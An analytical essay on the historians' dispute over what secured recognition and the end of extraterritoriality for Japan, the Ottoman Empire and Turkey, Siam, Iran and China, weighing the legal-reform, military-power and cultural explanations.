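# What Secured Recognition for Non-Western States: The Historians' Dispute

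## What recognition meant and how it is measured

Recognition, in international law and diplomacy, is the acceptance of a state by other states as a sovereign equal. In the middle of the nineteenth century, the states of Europe and the Americas generally recognized one another and withheld recognition, in whole or in part, from nearly everyone else. Over the following decades, the Western powers annexed most of the non-Western states they dealt with or turned them into protectorates, which kept their own rulers but answered to a stronger power. A few states instead became legal equals. Japan, Turkey, Siam (Thailand since 1939), Iran and China all lived for decades under arrangements that exempted foreigners from local law, and all five had negotiated an end to them by 1943. Historians, international lawyers and scholars of international relations still disagree about why these few succeeded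 when most did not.

Historians disagree about what secured recognition for non-Western states, partly because they use "recognition" for several outcomes that often came decades apart.

### Foreign courts on local soil

The subject centres on extraterritoriality, the right of foreigners to answer only to their own country's courts while living in another state. A British merchant in Yokohama who assaulted a Japanese porter went before a British consul. A Japanese trader with a claim against that merchant had to argue it in English before the same consul. Japanese in London had no such privilege. Hymans (2014), in *Why Recognize?*, a study of Britain's policy towards Japan, adds that some of these consular courts were shoddy and that Western merchants occasionally served as judges. The international relations scholar Turan Kayaoglu, in *Legal Imperialism* (2010), counts forty-four Western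 courts in the mid-1880s in Japan's treaty ports, the towns that the treaties had opened to foreign residents. China's ports and cities had sixty-two British, American and French courts around 1926.

The best-known case is the wreck of the *Normanton*. On 24 October 1886 this British freighter, bound from Yokohama to Kobe with 25 Japanese passengers, ran aground in a storm and sank. Captain John William Drake and most of his European crew escaped in the boats, but all 25 passengers died. Because Drake was British, no Japanese court could try him. The British consul at Kobe held a hearing in early November and cleared the whole crew, accepting their story that the passengers had not understood English and refused to come out.

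After an outcry in the Japanese press, the Japanese authorities brought charges, but had to do so in another British court, at Yokohama. The China Mail, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in December 1886 that a British Crown Prosecutor put the case and the jury found Drake guilty of manslaughter. The jurors added a rider saying that his position had been difficult and that they thought the passengers' unwillingness to move had made it worse. The judge, Nicholas Hannen, sentenced Drake to three months in prison and held that the families had no right to compensation.

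Kayaoglu opens with the *Normanton* case but stops at the acquittal, omitting the later conviction by a British court. This makes the system look more brazen than it was. Even so, Japan's government could act only as a complainant over the deaths of its own people in its own waters. The case was also not typical. According to the Japan Society's review of *The British Courts and Extra-territoriality in Japan, 1859–1899*, most criminal cases were fairly minor and shipping took up most of the courts' work.

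Small Western countries held the same right. In 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan killed 26 people, and a Belgian, Charles Edouard Joris, confessed to preparing and placing it. An Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium replied that only its consular courts could try a Belgian, and Kayaoglu recounts that the Ottoman government eventually let him go.

In Ottoman lands the practice was old and grew out of the capitulations, which granted legal and trading privileges to foreign merchants. Cobbing, in *A Victorian Embarrassment*, describes them as gifts from all-powerful sultans, among them Suleiman's to the king of France in 1536, which Europeans later came to regard as inherent rights. They caused little offence at first. Slys (2014), in *Exporting Legality*, points out that law in medieval Europe and the Mediterranean commonly followed the person rather than the territory, so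 allowing a foreign merchant his own judge was a matter of hospitality. The idea of sovereignty then changed. By 1836 the American jurist Henry Wheaton was calling exclusive civil and criminal legislation an essential right of every independent state. By that definition, a country with foreign courts on its soil was less than a full state, even if its rulers had freely allowed them.

Western states gained the same privilege in East Asia by treaty, often under threat of force. Historians call these agreements the unequal treaties because they imposed extraterritoriality and low fixed tariffs without giving the Asian party anything equivalent. Japan could charge no more than 5 per cent on imports, and Siam no more than 3 per cent.

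The treaties were also very hard to leave. Japan's had no expiry date, and they contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gives each signatory any privilege granted to another. Hymans shows how this worked in 1888, when Japan persuaded Mexico to sign an equal treaty. Mexico gave up its courts, and in exchange its citizens could live and trade in the Japanese interior. Britain and France at once claimed the same access for their own citizens, while keeping their courts. They did not press the claim because they thought the Mexican treaty harmless, but Tokyo learned that if it made a concession to one power, the others could claim it too and give nothing in return.

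Western governments justified all this by a standard of civilization, a loose test of laws, institutions and customs by which they judged whether other states deserved equal treatment. Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, told a Japanese embassy in 1872 that Britain would yield jurisdiction "in precise proportion to their advancement in enlightenment and civilization". But Cobbing finds that no stable standard ever emerged, and the tests that lawyers applied kept changing. *A conceptual history of recognition in British international legal thought* traces their shift from Christianity, civilisation and progress to drier questions about government and territory. Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law. A Treatise* (1912) still used the older language, describing the law between equal states as "a product of modern Christian civilisation".

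### Five outcomes under one name

At its most basic, writers use recognition to mean survival as an independent state. Hymans places the unequal treaties one short step from "state death", a term he takes from the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. Siam avoided state death, but Korea lost its independence when Japan annexed it in 1910.

Acceptance as a treaty partner requires only that other governments think a ruler can bind his country. European states had accepted the Ottoman Empire in this limited sense for centuries, and China and Japan received the same acceptance through the unequal treaties. Formally, a treaty is an agreement between equal and consenting parties, even when one signs under threat of force, and Slys treats that form as a legal fiction that concealed actual inequality.

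Formal membership is broader and means admission to international society, the group of states that accept common rules and treat one another as members. The Treaty of Paris of 1856 admitted the Ottoman Empire to the public law and "Concert" of Europe. Siam's equivalent was the Hague peace conference of 1899, which Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) calls the country's "formal entry into the family of nations". China, Japan, Persia and Turkey also sent delegates.

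Membership did not end the jurisdiction of foreign courts. Alexander von Siebold, a German who had worked for the Japanese government, wrote at the turn of the century that the Ottomans enjoyed the public law of Europe "in but a restricted sense", because foreigners there still answered to their own consuls. Nor did membership guarantee survival. Britain and France granted Hawai'i full sovereign rights in 1846, as Cobbing notes, but the kingdom no longer existed by the end of the century.

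Most scholars study the end of extraterritoriality and of tariff limits, partly because dated treaties record it. Even this outcome can have two dates. Japan regained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899, but the treaty that restored it also fixed many import duties for another twelve years.

No treaty conferred acceptance as a great power or a social equal. Hymans compares the formal position Japan had won by the end of the 1890s to that of Portugal or Peru, neither of which was considered a great power. Bartelson, in *Recognition*, cites recent scholarship on how an informal ranking among new members accompanied their admission. Japan soon showed some marks of higher rank. Kayaoglu observes that it successfully asserted its own extraterritorial claims in China and Korea only after the Western courts in Japan had closed, and that no other non-Western state did the same.

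The table sets formal membership beside the end of British jurisdiction.

| State | British jurisdiction begins | Landmark of formal membership | British jurisdiction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1856 | Hague conference, 1899 | 1899 |
| Ottoman Empire and Turkey | 1825 | Treaty of Paris, 1856 | 1923 |
| Iran (Persia) | 1825 | Hague conference, 1899 | 1928 |
| Siam (Thailand) | 1855 | Hague conference, 1899 | 1937 |
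| China | 1833 | Hague conference, 1899 | 1943 |

The first and last columns follow Kayaoglu, who generally counts from the moment the British state took over from its trading companies. The year 1825 therefore marks the end of the Levant Company, although English consuls had been judging English merchants in the region long before then. Foreign courts in Turkey ended sixty-seven years after the Ottoman Empire's admission. They ended forty-four years later in China than in Japan, although the rules of extraterritoriality in the two countries looked similar on paper, according to ChinaFile's summary of Pär Cassel's *Grounds of Judgment*.

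The date of Siam's recognition depends on which outcome is chosen, and the defensible dates span four decades. Its foreign ministry dates entry into the family of nations to 1899. Hymans places sovereign recognition in the 1920s, when Siam signed a series of revised treaties. Koompirochana, in a history of Siam's relations with Britain, counts 82 years of British extraterritoriality, which agrees with Kayaoglu's end date of 1937, while Cobbing gives 1938. The ministry also records that foreign governments kept a right to remove cases from Thai courts until 1940.

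Explanations that seem to conflict may therefore be answers to different questions. A historian who credits the rivalry between Britain and France is usually explaining why Siam survived the 1890s, while a lawyer who credits the legal codes Siam completed in 1935 is explaining why the last foreign courts closed, and both can be right. For Japan, new courts and codes might account for the treaty of 1894, and victory over Russia in 1905 for its acceptance as a great power, but neither would explain why Japanese emigrants still met racial barriers abroad.

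### The states that drop out of the story

Kayaoglu lists sixteen places where Britain exercised extraterritorial jurisdiction and records how it ended in each. In five it ended by negotiation, and these are the five states in the table. In the other eleven a colonial power took the country over:

- **By occupation:** Algeria (1830), Tunisia (1881) and Madagascar (1896), all by France; Samoa (1899), by Germany and the United States; Congo (1908), by Belgium; Korea (1910), by Japan.
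- **By protectorate:** Zanzibar and Tonga (both 1890), under Britain; Morocco (1912), under France; Tripoli (1912), under Italy; Egypt (1914), under Britain.

Once an empire had established its own jurisdiction in a country, the other powers gave up theirs, so the closing of foreign courts is a poor measure of recognition on its own. It happened in Japan when the state became an equal and in Korea when the state ceased to exist.

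Much of the literature is nonetheless based on the five. Kayaoglu's book covers Japan, the Ottoman Empire and China. In a review of it titled *Schattenboxen*, Berchtold (2011) thinks the three are well chosen because the age of extraterritoriality still figures in their foreign policy debates. That makes them worth reading about, but they are a weak basis for a causal claim because all three had the same outcome. Even if every successful state had reformed its laws, we could not tell whether reform made the difference without checking the unsuccessful ones.

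Some of the states that failed had the same features that people use to explain the successes. Egypt opened Mixed Courts in 1875, sharing jurisdiction with the foreign powers, and Cobbing reports that they worked well from the outset. Britain occupied the country seven years later. Korea and Siam were both buffer states between rival powers, but only Siam kept its independence. Hawai'i had been Christian since 1820 and still lost its independence. These cases show that no single advantage of law, rivalry or religion was enough on its own, but they do not refute more qualified versions of those arguments.

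The count of sixteen is too low. It leaves out Kuwait and Muscat, where British jurisdiction over non-Muslim foreigners lasted into the 1960s, and the many countries that European powers conquered without first setting up consular courts. Five in sixteen therefore probably overstates the odds.

### What "secured" could mean

The claim that something secured recognition may mean that it was necessary, so that no state gained equality without it. A single exception would disprove this. The claim may also mean that it was sufficient, so that every state that had it gained equality, which can be tested against the eleven failures. Or it may mean that it determined when recognition came. Japan's reforms began in the late 1860s, and Britain signed an equal treaty with Japan in 1894. A condition that built up over a quarter of a century cannot by itself explain why Britain signed in that year and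 not in 1884.

Hymans builds his account on this last distinction. He proposes that shared norms determine which states qualify for recognition, and that the self-interest of the leading powers then determines how quickly and smoothly they get it. The distinction is useful whether or not he is right about Japan, because many writers argue that something caused recognition without saying whether they think it made a state eligible or affected how quickly and smoothly recognition came.

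Four explanations dominate the dispute. The first, of which Kayaoglu's is a leading version, is that non-Western governments won equality by building legal systems that Western governments would trust with their own citizens. The second is that military strength won it, because the great powers conceded equality to states they could no longer safely coerce. The third is that rivalry among the great powers gave weaker states room to bargain and gave each power a motive to keep its competitors out. The fourth is that the barrier was fundamentally racial and religious, so admission depended on how far Western governments were willing to lower it.

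## The case for legal reform

According to the legal explanation, Western governments were broadly sincere when they promised to close their own courts in non-Western states once those states improved their courts and legal codes. Gerrit Gong worked out the most detailed version of this test for recognition in *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society* (1984), which traces how China, Japan and Siam gave up their own ideas of world order for Europe's. Kayaoglu later narrowed the test to law and tried to show that law decided the outcome.

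### Gong's five requirements

In its most developed form, according to Gong, the standard had five requirements, which Prott (1987) lists in a review of the book. A civilized state:

- guaranteed life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners;
- had an organized and reasonably efficient bureaucracy, with some capacity for self-defence;
- kept to international law, including the laws of war, and had courts, codes and published laws that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike;
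- maintained permanent channels for diplomacy;
- followed the accepted customs of civilized society, which ruled out polygamy, slavery and suttee, the burning of widows.

Gong treats the list as a qualifying test. In Prott's summary, non-European states could not escape the capitulations until Europeans judged that those states' internal regimes met the minimum. Gong belongs to the English School, a tradition in international relations that studies international society. Its members admit that Western states sometimes used the test as a cover for aggression, but hold that it was also a real test that non-Western states could and did pass.

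The list is too broad to isolate the effect of legal reform. The third requirement is mostly about law, as is much of the first, but self-defence fits the military explanation and the ban on polygamy fits the cultural one. A state that met every requirement would have had working courts, an army and approved marriage customs, so its admission would not show which of them had mattered. Gong also points out that the test was circular, because the requirements were the norms of liberal European civilization and a country with different norms failed by definition.

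### From a theory of law to foreign courts

Kayaoglu proposed a more specific theory in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (2007) and developed it in his 2010 book. According to this theory, which he calls a state-building explanation, Western powers kept their courts in a country until its rulers had brought its law under state control.

The English philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Austin held that law consists of commands that a sovereign state legislates and backs with force. This doctrine, legal positivism, came to dominate British legal thinking in the nineteenth century. Much of what governed daily life in Asia did not count as law under this doctrine, because rulers there shared legal authority with religious courts, merchant bodies and local communities. Kayaoglu argues that Western jurists therefore denied that these states were fully sovereign, and that a state without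 this kind of sovereignty had no recognized claim to try foreigners.

The same doctrine changed how Britain ran its courts abroad. Under a royal charter, the Levant Company's merchants had made and enforced their own rules, an arrangement that fitted positivist theory no better than a village council did. A year after the British state took over from the company, the government's lawyers questioned whether the Crown could administer law abroad without Parliament's authority. A report by the barrister James Hope-Scott led to the Foreign Jurisdiction Act of 1843, which let the Crown exercise jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire as fully as if it had conquered the country. Lord Aberdeen, the foreign secretary, told his consuls in 1844 that the Christian powers stood in Turkey "in the place of the territorial Sovereign".

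If the lack of state law justified foreign courts, a state could remove that justification by establishing such law. Kayaoglu divides the remedy into three parts. Published codes tell foreign traders and their governments what rights they have. State courts across the country enforce those rights. Courts of appeal make the ruler answerable for a bad judgment, because an identifiable authority can correct it. Before such reforms, foreign merchants were at a disadvantage because local people knew the customs and one another. Consular courts shifted the advantage to the foreigners rather than removing it. A uniform legal system offered Western governments more trade and investment, at lower risk, in return for giving up their courts.

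Non-Western governments also argued that foreign courts violated sovereign equality, and that these courts were biased and failed to keep foreigners in order. The Ottomans made the first argument at Paris in 1856 and obtained a promise that a commission would examine their judicial system, but the commission never met. The second argument backfired in China. After complaints about unruly Americans there, Congress created a United States Court for China in 1906, which tightened American jurisdiction instead of ending it. Kayaoglu concludes that legal reform was the only approach that worked.

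### Three refusals and three concessions

Kayaoglu measures reform against an ideal legal system, which has a constitution and a complete set of codes covering civil, commercial and criminal law and both civil and criminal procedure. Its courts are numerous and widely spread, apply the same law everywhere and have a hierarchy of appeal above them. Its judges are trained, live on a state salary and have no administrative duties. He examines six moments, a refusal and a concession for each of three countries, and takes Britain's decision as the outcome because other Western states usually followed it.

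| Country | Britain keeps its courts | What the country already had | Britain gives up its courts | Legal reform that Kayaoglu credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo conference, 1882 | Cultural reforms | 1894–1899 | Reforms of the 1880s |
| Ottoman Empire and Turkey | Paris conference, 1856 | Military success, an alliance, cultural reforms | Lausanne conference, 1922–1923 | Republican reforms of the 1920s |
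| China | Washington conference, 1921 | A military alliance | Second World War (1943) | Nationalist reforms of the 1930s |

The refusals are the stronger part of this evidence. The Ottoman Empire had just won the Crimean War alongside Britain and France when it came to Paris in 1856, but the foreign courts stayed. Japan had Westernized many of its customs by 1882 but had not finished a civil or commercial code, and it too gained nothing. Victory, alliance and Westernization were therefore not enough.

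The concessions are harder to interpret. Each came years after the refusal it is paired with, so anything that grew in between could have caused it. Kayaoglu has only six moments in which to track five possible causes: the gap in power, the influence of merchants and missionaries on Western governments, rivalry among the great powers, the perception that a country was civilized, and legal reform. He expects several of these causes to rise together, and tries to separate them by tracing the reasons officials gave in government papers, parliamentary debates and consular reports.

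The dates also fit unevenly. The Turkish republic, whose reforms he credits, was founded in October 1923, three months after the powers had agreed at Lausanne to give up their courts. In *China's Struggle for Sovereignty*, Kayaoglu (2010) acknowledges that the Chinese government was hardly lobbying when Britain and the United States took the initiative in 1943. He attributes that concession partly to an American-led turn against extraterritoriality, which is a different cause from Chinese courts and codes.

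In its careful form, Kayaoglu's claim is that legal reform was necessary but not sufficient. Western states might give up their courts in a country only after it had institutionalized its law. He names one exception, the Soviet government, which renounced Russian jurisdiction in Turkey after the 1917 revolution out of anti-imperialist conviction and a wish to end its isolation. Mexico does not fit the claim either, since in 1888 it gave up the right to its own courts in Japan in exchange for access to the country. But neither state led the others, so the claim may still hold for Britain. Kayaoglu also grants that a government that meets one demand may face another, so he keeps power and Westernization in his account as enabling conditions.

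### Patterns that power does not explain

Kayaoglu argues that power alone cannot explain where foreign courts existed. Europeans and Americans in Latin America complained of lawlessness and asked for immunity from local courts, just as they did in Asia. In Uruguay they demanded consular jurisdiction but obtained only a short-lived commission in 1857, on which one Frenchman, one Englishman and two Uruguayans considered British and French claims. Western states were strong enough to insist on more, yet they never imposed extraterritoriality in Latin America or on the weaker states of Europe.

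"Never" is too strong, because for about 36 years, until 1844, Brazil had a "conservative judge of the British nation", chosen by British residents to hear civil and criminal cases involving British subjects. Staffen (2024), in *O Juiz Conservador da Nação Britânica e a Constituição do Império*, traces the office to medieval privileges in Portugal. According to Elucidário Madeirense's *Conservador dos Inglêses*, the British in Madeira also chose their own judge until an 1842 treaty ended the right. This was not quite a consular court, since the Portuguese government had to confirm their choice, but a Brazilian in a dispute with a Briton still went before a judge the British had chosen.

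In other respects Brazil suits the legal explanation well. Its 1824 constitution abolished special jurisdictions, but Britain secured a treaty clause in 1827 that kept the judge until Brazil had a satisfactory substitute. The 1832 code of criminal procedure gradually reduced the judge's powers. Staffen recounts that when Brazil abolished the office in 1844, British residents told Lord Aberdeen they could trust Brazilian justice because merchants of other nations suffered no injustice under it. But the treaty was about to expire, so reform may only have made the loss easier for Britain to accept.

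The Latin American evidence has a more serious weakness. Kayaoglu describes legal conditions there as similar to those in Asia. If they were, then poor courts alone did not bring foreign jurisdiction, and the comparison weakens the legal explanation as well as the one based on power. Religion distinguishes the cases better. Hope-Scott's report advised that Britain had to accept local jurisdiction in Christian states but could set up courts in non-Christian ones, where ideas of morality and justice differed. Between 1842 and 1844 the British lost their special judges in Madeira and Brazil, while Parliament put British courts in the Ottoman Empire on a firmer footing. Kayaoglu can fairly reply that his theory concerns when foreign courts closed, not where they opened, but then Latin America provides no support for the legal-reform explanation.

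Kayaoglu also cites small Western powers such as Belgium, Greece and Switzerland, which all had extraterritorial rights in the Ottoman Empire or China. Greek merchants competed directly with British ones in Ottoman markets, and Kayaoglu asks why Britain would have used its military leverage to secure a competitor's privileges. A defender of the power explanation can answer that Britain did not have to do anything extra, because once a host had given way to a great power, small states could ask for the same terms. They could also use these rights at little expense by relying on other countries' officials. In Japan, British consuls acted for Spain, and Dutch consular courts usually acted for Sweden and Norway.

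Kayaoglu considers a related answer, that Britain gained by representing the whole "civilized" world. He replies that this already assumes a division between civilized and uncivilized states, which power cannot explain. This is a good reply, but it favours the cultural explanation. Belgians were exempt from Ottoman courts because Belgium counted as Western. The fact that small powers held such privileges does not show whether better Ottoman courts would have ended them.

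His last comparison concerns large non-Western states. The Ottoman Empire had an interest in the Muslim minorities of the small Balkan states, and its sultan claimed religious authority as caliph, yet it never sought jurisdiction there. This is the weakest of the three inferences, because we would expect the same restraint from a weak empire if power explained who sought jurisdiction abroad, and Kayaoglu himself cites the empire's geopolitical weakness to explain why Europeans kept their courts in its territory.

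He also calls Japan the only non-Western state to claim extraterritoriality, but his own table of treaties includes Hawai'i, which gained the right in Japan in 1871. Hawai'i was a small Polynesian kingdom, so neither military power nor a strictly racial barrier explains why it gained this right. A religious barrier might, since Hawai'i was Christian.

Kayaoglu accepts that all three patterns support scholars who stress culture and ideas. The patterns are good evidence that power was not enough, but they do not show whether the barrier was legal or cultural. The case for law in particular has to rest on the timing of the concessions.

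### Who judged the reforms

Gong's account does not explain how a country came to pass the test. Englehart (2010), in *Representing civilization*, objects that Gong concentrates on treaty negotiations, although a treaty only confirmed a judgment Europeans had already made. Siam's rulers first had to persuade European elites that they were civilized people, partly through the king's personal diplomacy in Europe. Many other countries sought recognition in much the same way and failed, so negotiating cannot explain Siam's success.

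Kayaoglu's theory partly answers this objection by identifying non-Western rulers' own reasons to reform. Extraterritoriality limited their power to tax foreigners, and some of their own subjects acquired foreign protection to avoid taxes too. Centralized courts also strengthened rulers against domestic rivals. Religious scholars in the Ottoman Empire resisted reform, but across these countries the popular wish to be rid of foreign courts helped reformers justify overriding such opponents. These motives explain why societies with very different traditions built similar legal systems, but not why Europeans found some countries' reforms credible and others not.

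Another objection is that the standard was vague and those who applied it had an interest in the outcome. According to *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept*, nobody ever codified the criteria, and Europeans generally measured others by the forms of government that prevailed in Europe at the time. Western merchants and missionaries benefited from extraterritoriality and could press their governments to keep it. The commission that finally examined China's courts and rejected China's case in 1926 consisted, by Kayaoglu's description, of Western diplomats and jurists.

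Kayaoglu's narrower measure deals with some of the vagueness. A historian can check whether a commercial code existed or whether judges had legal training much more easily than whether a country was civilized. But London decided when the courts were good enough. Reform could still have helped under this elastic standard, because Granville had publicly promised in 1872 to yield jurisdiction as Japan advanced. Each defect that Japan removed would have left the British government with fewer excuses and made refusal more awkward, even if reform never created much trust.

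### Real reform and its appearance

Gong recognizes that the standard was partly subjective, since a country could reform in all five areas and still seem uncivilized to the people judging it. Kayaoglu takes this to imply, for Gong's theory, that Western governments may have closed their courts more because they perceived a state as belonging to international society than because of its actual qualifications.

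In *Reconstituting sovereignty*, his thesis on the Ottoman Empire's last years, Winrow (2020) argues that scholars should study recognition apart from state-building, since the empire had existed for centuries before European states accepted it as an equal. Its reformers after 1908 changed institutions, but they also worked to present the empire as a state that Europeans could recognize as sovereign.

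If foreign courts closed soon after a state completed its codes, the codes may have made justice safer for foreigners, or they may only have made the country look more European. These explanations are hard to tell apart because Western governments had little direct evidence of how local courts would treat their citizens. While their citizens were exempt from those courts, the governments had to rely on outward signs such as printed codes and the training of judges, which are largely the same signs that Kayaoglu counts. Brazil was unusual because British residents could watch how its courts treated merchants from other nations. There were few such cases in Japan before 1899 because nearly every Western state had an exemption there.

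Cases where practice and reputation diverged would help separate the two. Egypt, with its Mixed Courts, comes close to being such a case, but Kayaoglu excludes colonized countries from his comparison, arguing that every theory predicts foreign courts will end once an empire takes over.

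## The case for military power

In *The Book of Tea* (1906), the Japanese art critic Kakuzo Okakura protested that the average Westerner had regarded Japan as barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, but "calls her civilised since she began to commit wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields". Japan had beaten Russia in Manchuria in 1905. Okakura added that the Japanese would gladly stay barbarians if civilization depended on the glory of war.

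Several scholars argue that Western states respected force, or proof of the capacity for it, and that talk of civilization largely covered this up. Their explanation has one advantage over the legal one, which is that foreign governments had few chances to see how a Japanese judge would treat a European but could see how Japan fought. *Sovereignty and "Civilization"* (Lai 2014) recounts how Western observers followed the fighting in Japan's war with China in 1894–95 from the decks of British warships. Europeans had sold ships and munitions to both sides and wanted to know how the equipment performed.

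Military strength could make a country too difficult to conquer, make it worth having as an ally, or, as Okakura alleged, serve as a badge of civilization. Each would affect recognition differently. A country that is too difficult to conquer keeps its independence, but that alone gives Britain no reason to close its consular courts there.

### A standard nobody could state

Lai disputes Gong's five-part standard of civilization, arguing that international lawyers of the period never agreed on any such test. Thomas Walker called civilization a "purely relative" term. Thomas Lawrence wrote in 1895 that no general rule could settle how much of it a state needed, and later left each case to the powers that had to deal with it. The lawyers also disagreed about procedure. William Hall thought that a new member hardly needed to expressly accede, whereas Lawrence required acceptance by all existing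 members, or at least the most important ones.

Lai concludes that "civilization" was too vague to work as a rule of admission. Diplomats decided each case for reasons of state, and the word made their decisions look respectable. It also gave non-Western governments some hope, because the test had no fixed content and they could always try harder to pass it.

Japan's leaders had heard a similar view from Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. The embassy to which Granville promised gradual concessions in 1872 went on to Berlin, where Bismarck gave it a dinner on 15 March 1873. He told his guests that the great powers used the law of nations when it suited them and turned to force when it did not, so obeying it made a small country no safer. According to Lai, Germany was the only country the embassy visited twice. In 1872 the writer Fukuzawa Yukichi, who was close to Japan's political leaders,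 had described international law as the principle of heaven, but in 1878 he wrote that a hundred volumes of it were not equal to the power of a cannon.

Bismarck's speech helps explain what Japanese leaders came to believe, but not why Western governments later gave way. The lawyers' vagueness is also limited as evidence, because it shows only that the powers were free to decide as they liked. They could have chosen to reward strength, good courts or Christianity.

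Lai's comparison with China is more helpful, though it partly counts against the military explanation. The Chinese and Japanese fleets of 1894 had a similar total tonnage. Yet the Oxford jurist Thomas Holland, speaking soon after the war, said the two countries had already differed in standing before it began. He said the family of nations had admitted Japan "on probation", while China was only a candidate. His reasons included China's neglect of the Geneva Convention and the state of its courts and legal codes. Tonnage is a crude measure of strength, but if naval power had decided a country's standing, Holland should have ranked the two much closer together.

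The war then widened the gap. Holland said that it had "destroyed the reputation of one empire and made that of another". He condemned the Japanese troops' four-day massacre of civilians at Port Arthur but still judged Japan's conduct as a whole worthy of the most civilized nations of Western Europe. A defeated Japan would probably not have received such a lenient verdict.

Japanese lawyers then worked to secure this reputation in Europe. Lai recounts that Ariga Nagao and Takahashi Sakue, the wartime legal advisers to Japan's army and navy, published accounts of the war in French and English between 1896 and 1899 that presented Japan as law-abiding and China as barbarous. Almost nobody in China could reply in a European language and in the terms of international law, so Japan won the legal argument as well as the war. Lai does not claim that the military victory led automatically to the legal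 one.

### International society with two faces

Suzuki (2005) connects force and civilization more closely in *China, Japan, and the Janus-Faced European International Society*. Suzuki argues that international society, like the Roman god Janus, had two faces. Its members used law and diplomacy to coexist with one another, but they coerced outsiders and justified this as a duty to civilize them. Suzuki thinks English School writers such as Gong concentrate on the cooperation and play down the coercion.

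If Suzuki is right, a government that wanted admission also had to show that it could coerce others. He interprets Japan's early expeditions as attempts to show this. In 1874 Japan sent troops to Taiwan to punish people it called savages. Two years later it used warships to obtain an unequal treaty from Korea, much as the American navy had opened Japan in the 1850s. Japanese officials also took care over their manners. When the statesman Itō Hirobumi negotiated with China over Korea in 1885, he spoke English and repeatedly cited international law. Suzuki reproduces a Japanese picture from 1894 in which a soldier in Western clothing shoots a Chinese opium smoker, and the word "civilization" comes out of the gun.

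At least one Western diplomat saw the war the same way. In February 1895 Charles Denby, the American minister in Peking, reported that "Japan is now doing for China what the United States did for Japan". Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, quotes this dispatch in a study of how Japanese jurists and thinkers before the Second World War used the language of civilization for imperial ends.

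Shahabuddin finds that the meaning of "civilization" shifted in Japan. In 1875 Fukuzawa recommended Western civilization chiefly as a means of self-defence, because he believed that advanced countries would control backward ones. As the unequal treaties stayed in force, many Japanese writers concluded that the real test of civilization was having an empire. The journalist Tokutomi Sohō abandoned his liberal views during the war with China and wrote that victory had proved civilization was "not a monopoly of the white man". He argued that Japan should now dominate and civilize its neighbours.

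A French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, advised Japan on the legal defense of its Taiwan expedition. Citing European authorities on occupation, Japan argued that China did not effectively govern the east of the island and so had no sovereignty there to infringe. In the 1874 settlement, China accepted that Japan had acted rightfully to protect its subjects. A year later Japan ordered the Ryukyu Islands to stop sending tribute missions to China, and told their officials that the law of nations did not allow a country to be subordinate to two states at once.

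Suzuki and Shahabuddin disagree about how much of its imperialism Japan learned from Europe. Suzuki treats Japanese imperialism as part of Japan's entry into European international society. Shahabuddin points out that Japanese rulers had for centuries claimed to rank above Korea within an East Asian order centred on China, and had repeatedly reworked the region's prevailing ideas of superiority. That would mean Japan adopted Europe's vocabulary for claims to superiority it was already making. Either way, Japanese leaders had reason to think that conquest would raise Japan's standing.

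In Suzuki's version of the military explanation, a state had to be strong and to use its strength in ways that Europeans recognized as their own. China, too, bought Western technology and built up its heavy industry to become "rich and powerful", but it did not remodel its political institutions on Europe's or seek membership.

Both studies rely heavily on Japanese writings, which are good evidence of what the writers thought the West wanted. Checking whether the writers were right requires looking at what Western governments did after Japan's victories.

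### What Japan gained from its wars

Japan's first reward was territory, only part of which it could keep. Under the peace treaty of April 1895, China ceded Taiwan and the Liaodong Peninsula, where Port Arthur stands, and agreed to pay a large indemnity. Within a week Russia, Germany and France pressed Japan to give up the peninsula. Japan gave way to this Triple Intervention, and in 1898 Russia leased Port Arthur.

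The war plainly caused Japan's gains, but the intervention is hard to reconcile with the view that victory brought equality, because three powers that had not fought in the war forced a change in the peace treaty. The intervention does fit the broader claim that force governed these relations, since Japan could not fight all three powers and so lost the peninsula. Japan then spent much of the indemnity on its army and navy.

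Okakura credited the same war with a larger success, the end of European jurisdiction in Japan. In *The Awakening of Japan*, which Shahabuddin quotes, he wrote that Europe agreed to this only after the war had revealed Japan's military strength and its "high standard of international morality". Shahabuddin also concludes that the powers agreed to renegotiate only after Japan had won. This cannot be true of Britain, which signed its treaty on 16 July 1894, about two weeks before Japan declared war. Other Western states signed during the following year, and the war may have led some of them to sign sooner.

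Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, and Hayashi Tadasu, the Japanese minister in London, signed the Anglo-Japanese alliance on 30 January 1902. EBSCO's *Anglo-Japanese Treaty Brings Japan into World Markets* describes the treaty as raising Japan from a second-class to a first-class power. In *Empire Ascendant*, the historian Cees Heere (2019) says more cautiously that the alliance legitimized Japan's part in great-power diplomacy. The alliance also shielded Japan from foreign rivals and let Britain concentrate on Germany.

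Military strength must have mattered here, because a defensive alliance with a state that cannot fight is worth very little. Japan had shown it could fight by winning in 1895. But Britain waited nearly seven years after that victory, and without European rivals it would hardly have wanted an Asian ally. The alliance also complicates Okakura's later remark, because Britain accepted Japan as a partner two years before Japan went to war with Russia.

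The war with Russia is a more plausible cause of Japan's next promotion in diplomatic rank. At that time the great powers exchanged ambassadors mainly with one another and sent lower-ranking ministers, who headed legations, to most other countries. Immediately after the war, according to Adam Matthew Publications' *Foreign Office Files for Japan and the Far East*, the great powers opened embassies in Tokyo, and Japan raised its legations in London, Washington, St Petersburg and four other capitals to embassies. Claude MacDonald became the first British ambassador to Japan in November 1905. The United States upgraded its legation in 1906, according to a chronology from the American Center Japan.

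*Britain & Japan*, a collection of biographical portraits, instead links the embassies to the alliance of 1902. The alliance may have helped, but MacDonald's appointment came nearly four years after it and only about two months after the peace with Russia. According to the same book, British diplomats in 1900 regarded Peking as a more important post than Tokyo, yet the mission in Peking was still a legation after Tokyo had become an embassy.

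*World War Zero*, an article on the war's global impact, points out that nobody outside Japan expected Russia to lose when the fighting began. Because Japan's military reputation changed far more between 1904 and 1905 than its courts and legal codes did, the embassies are the easiest of its gains in status to attribute to a war.

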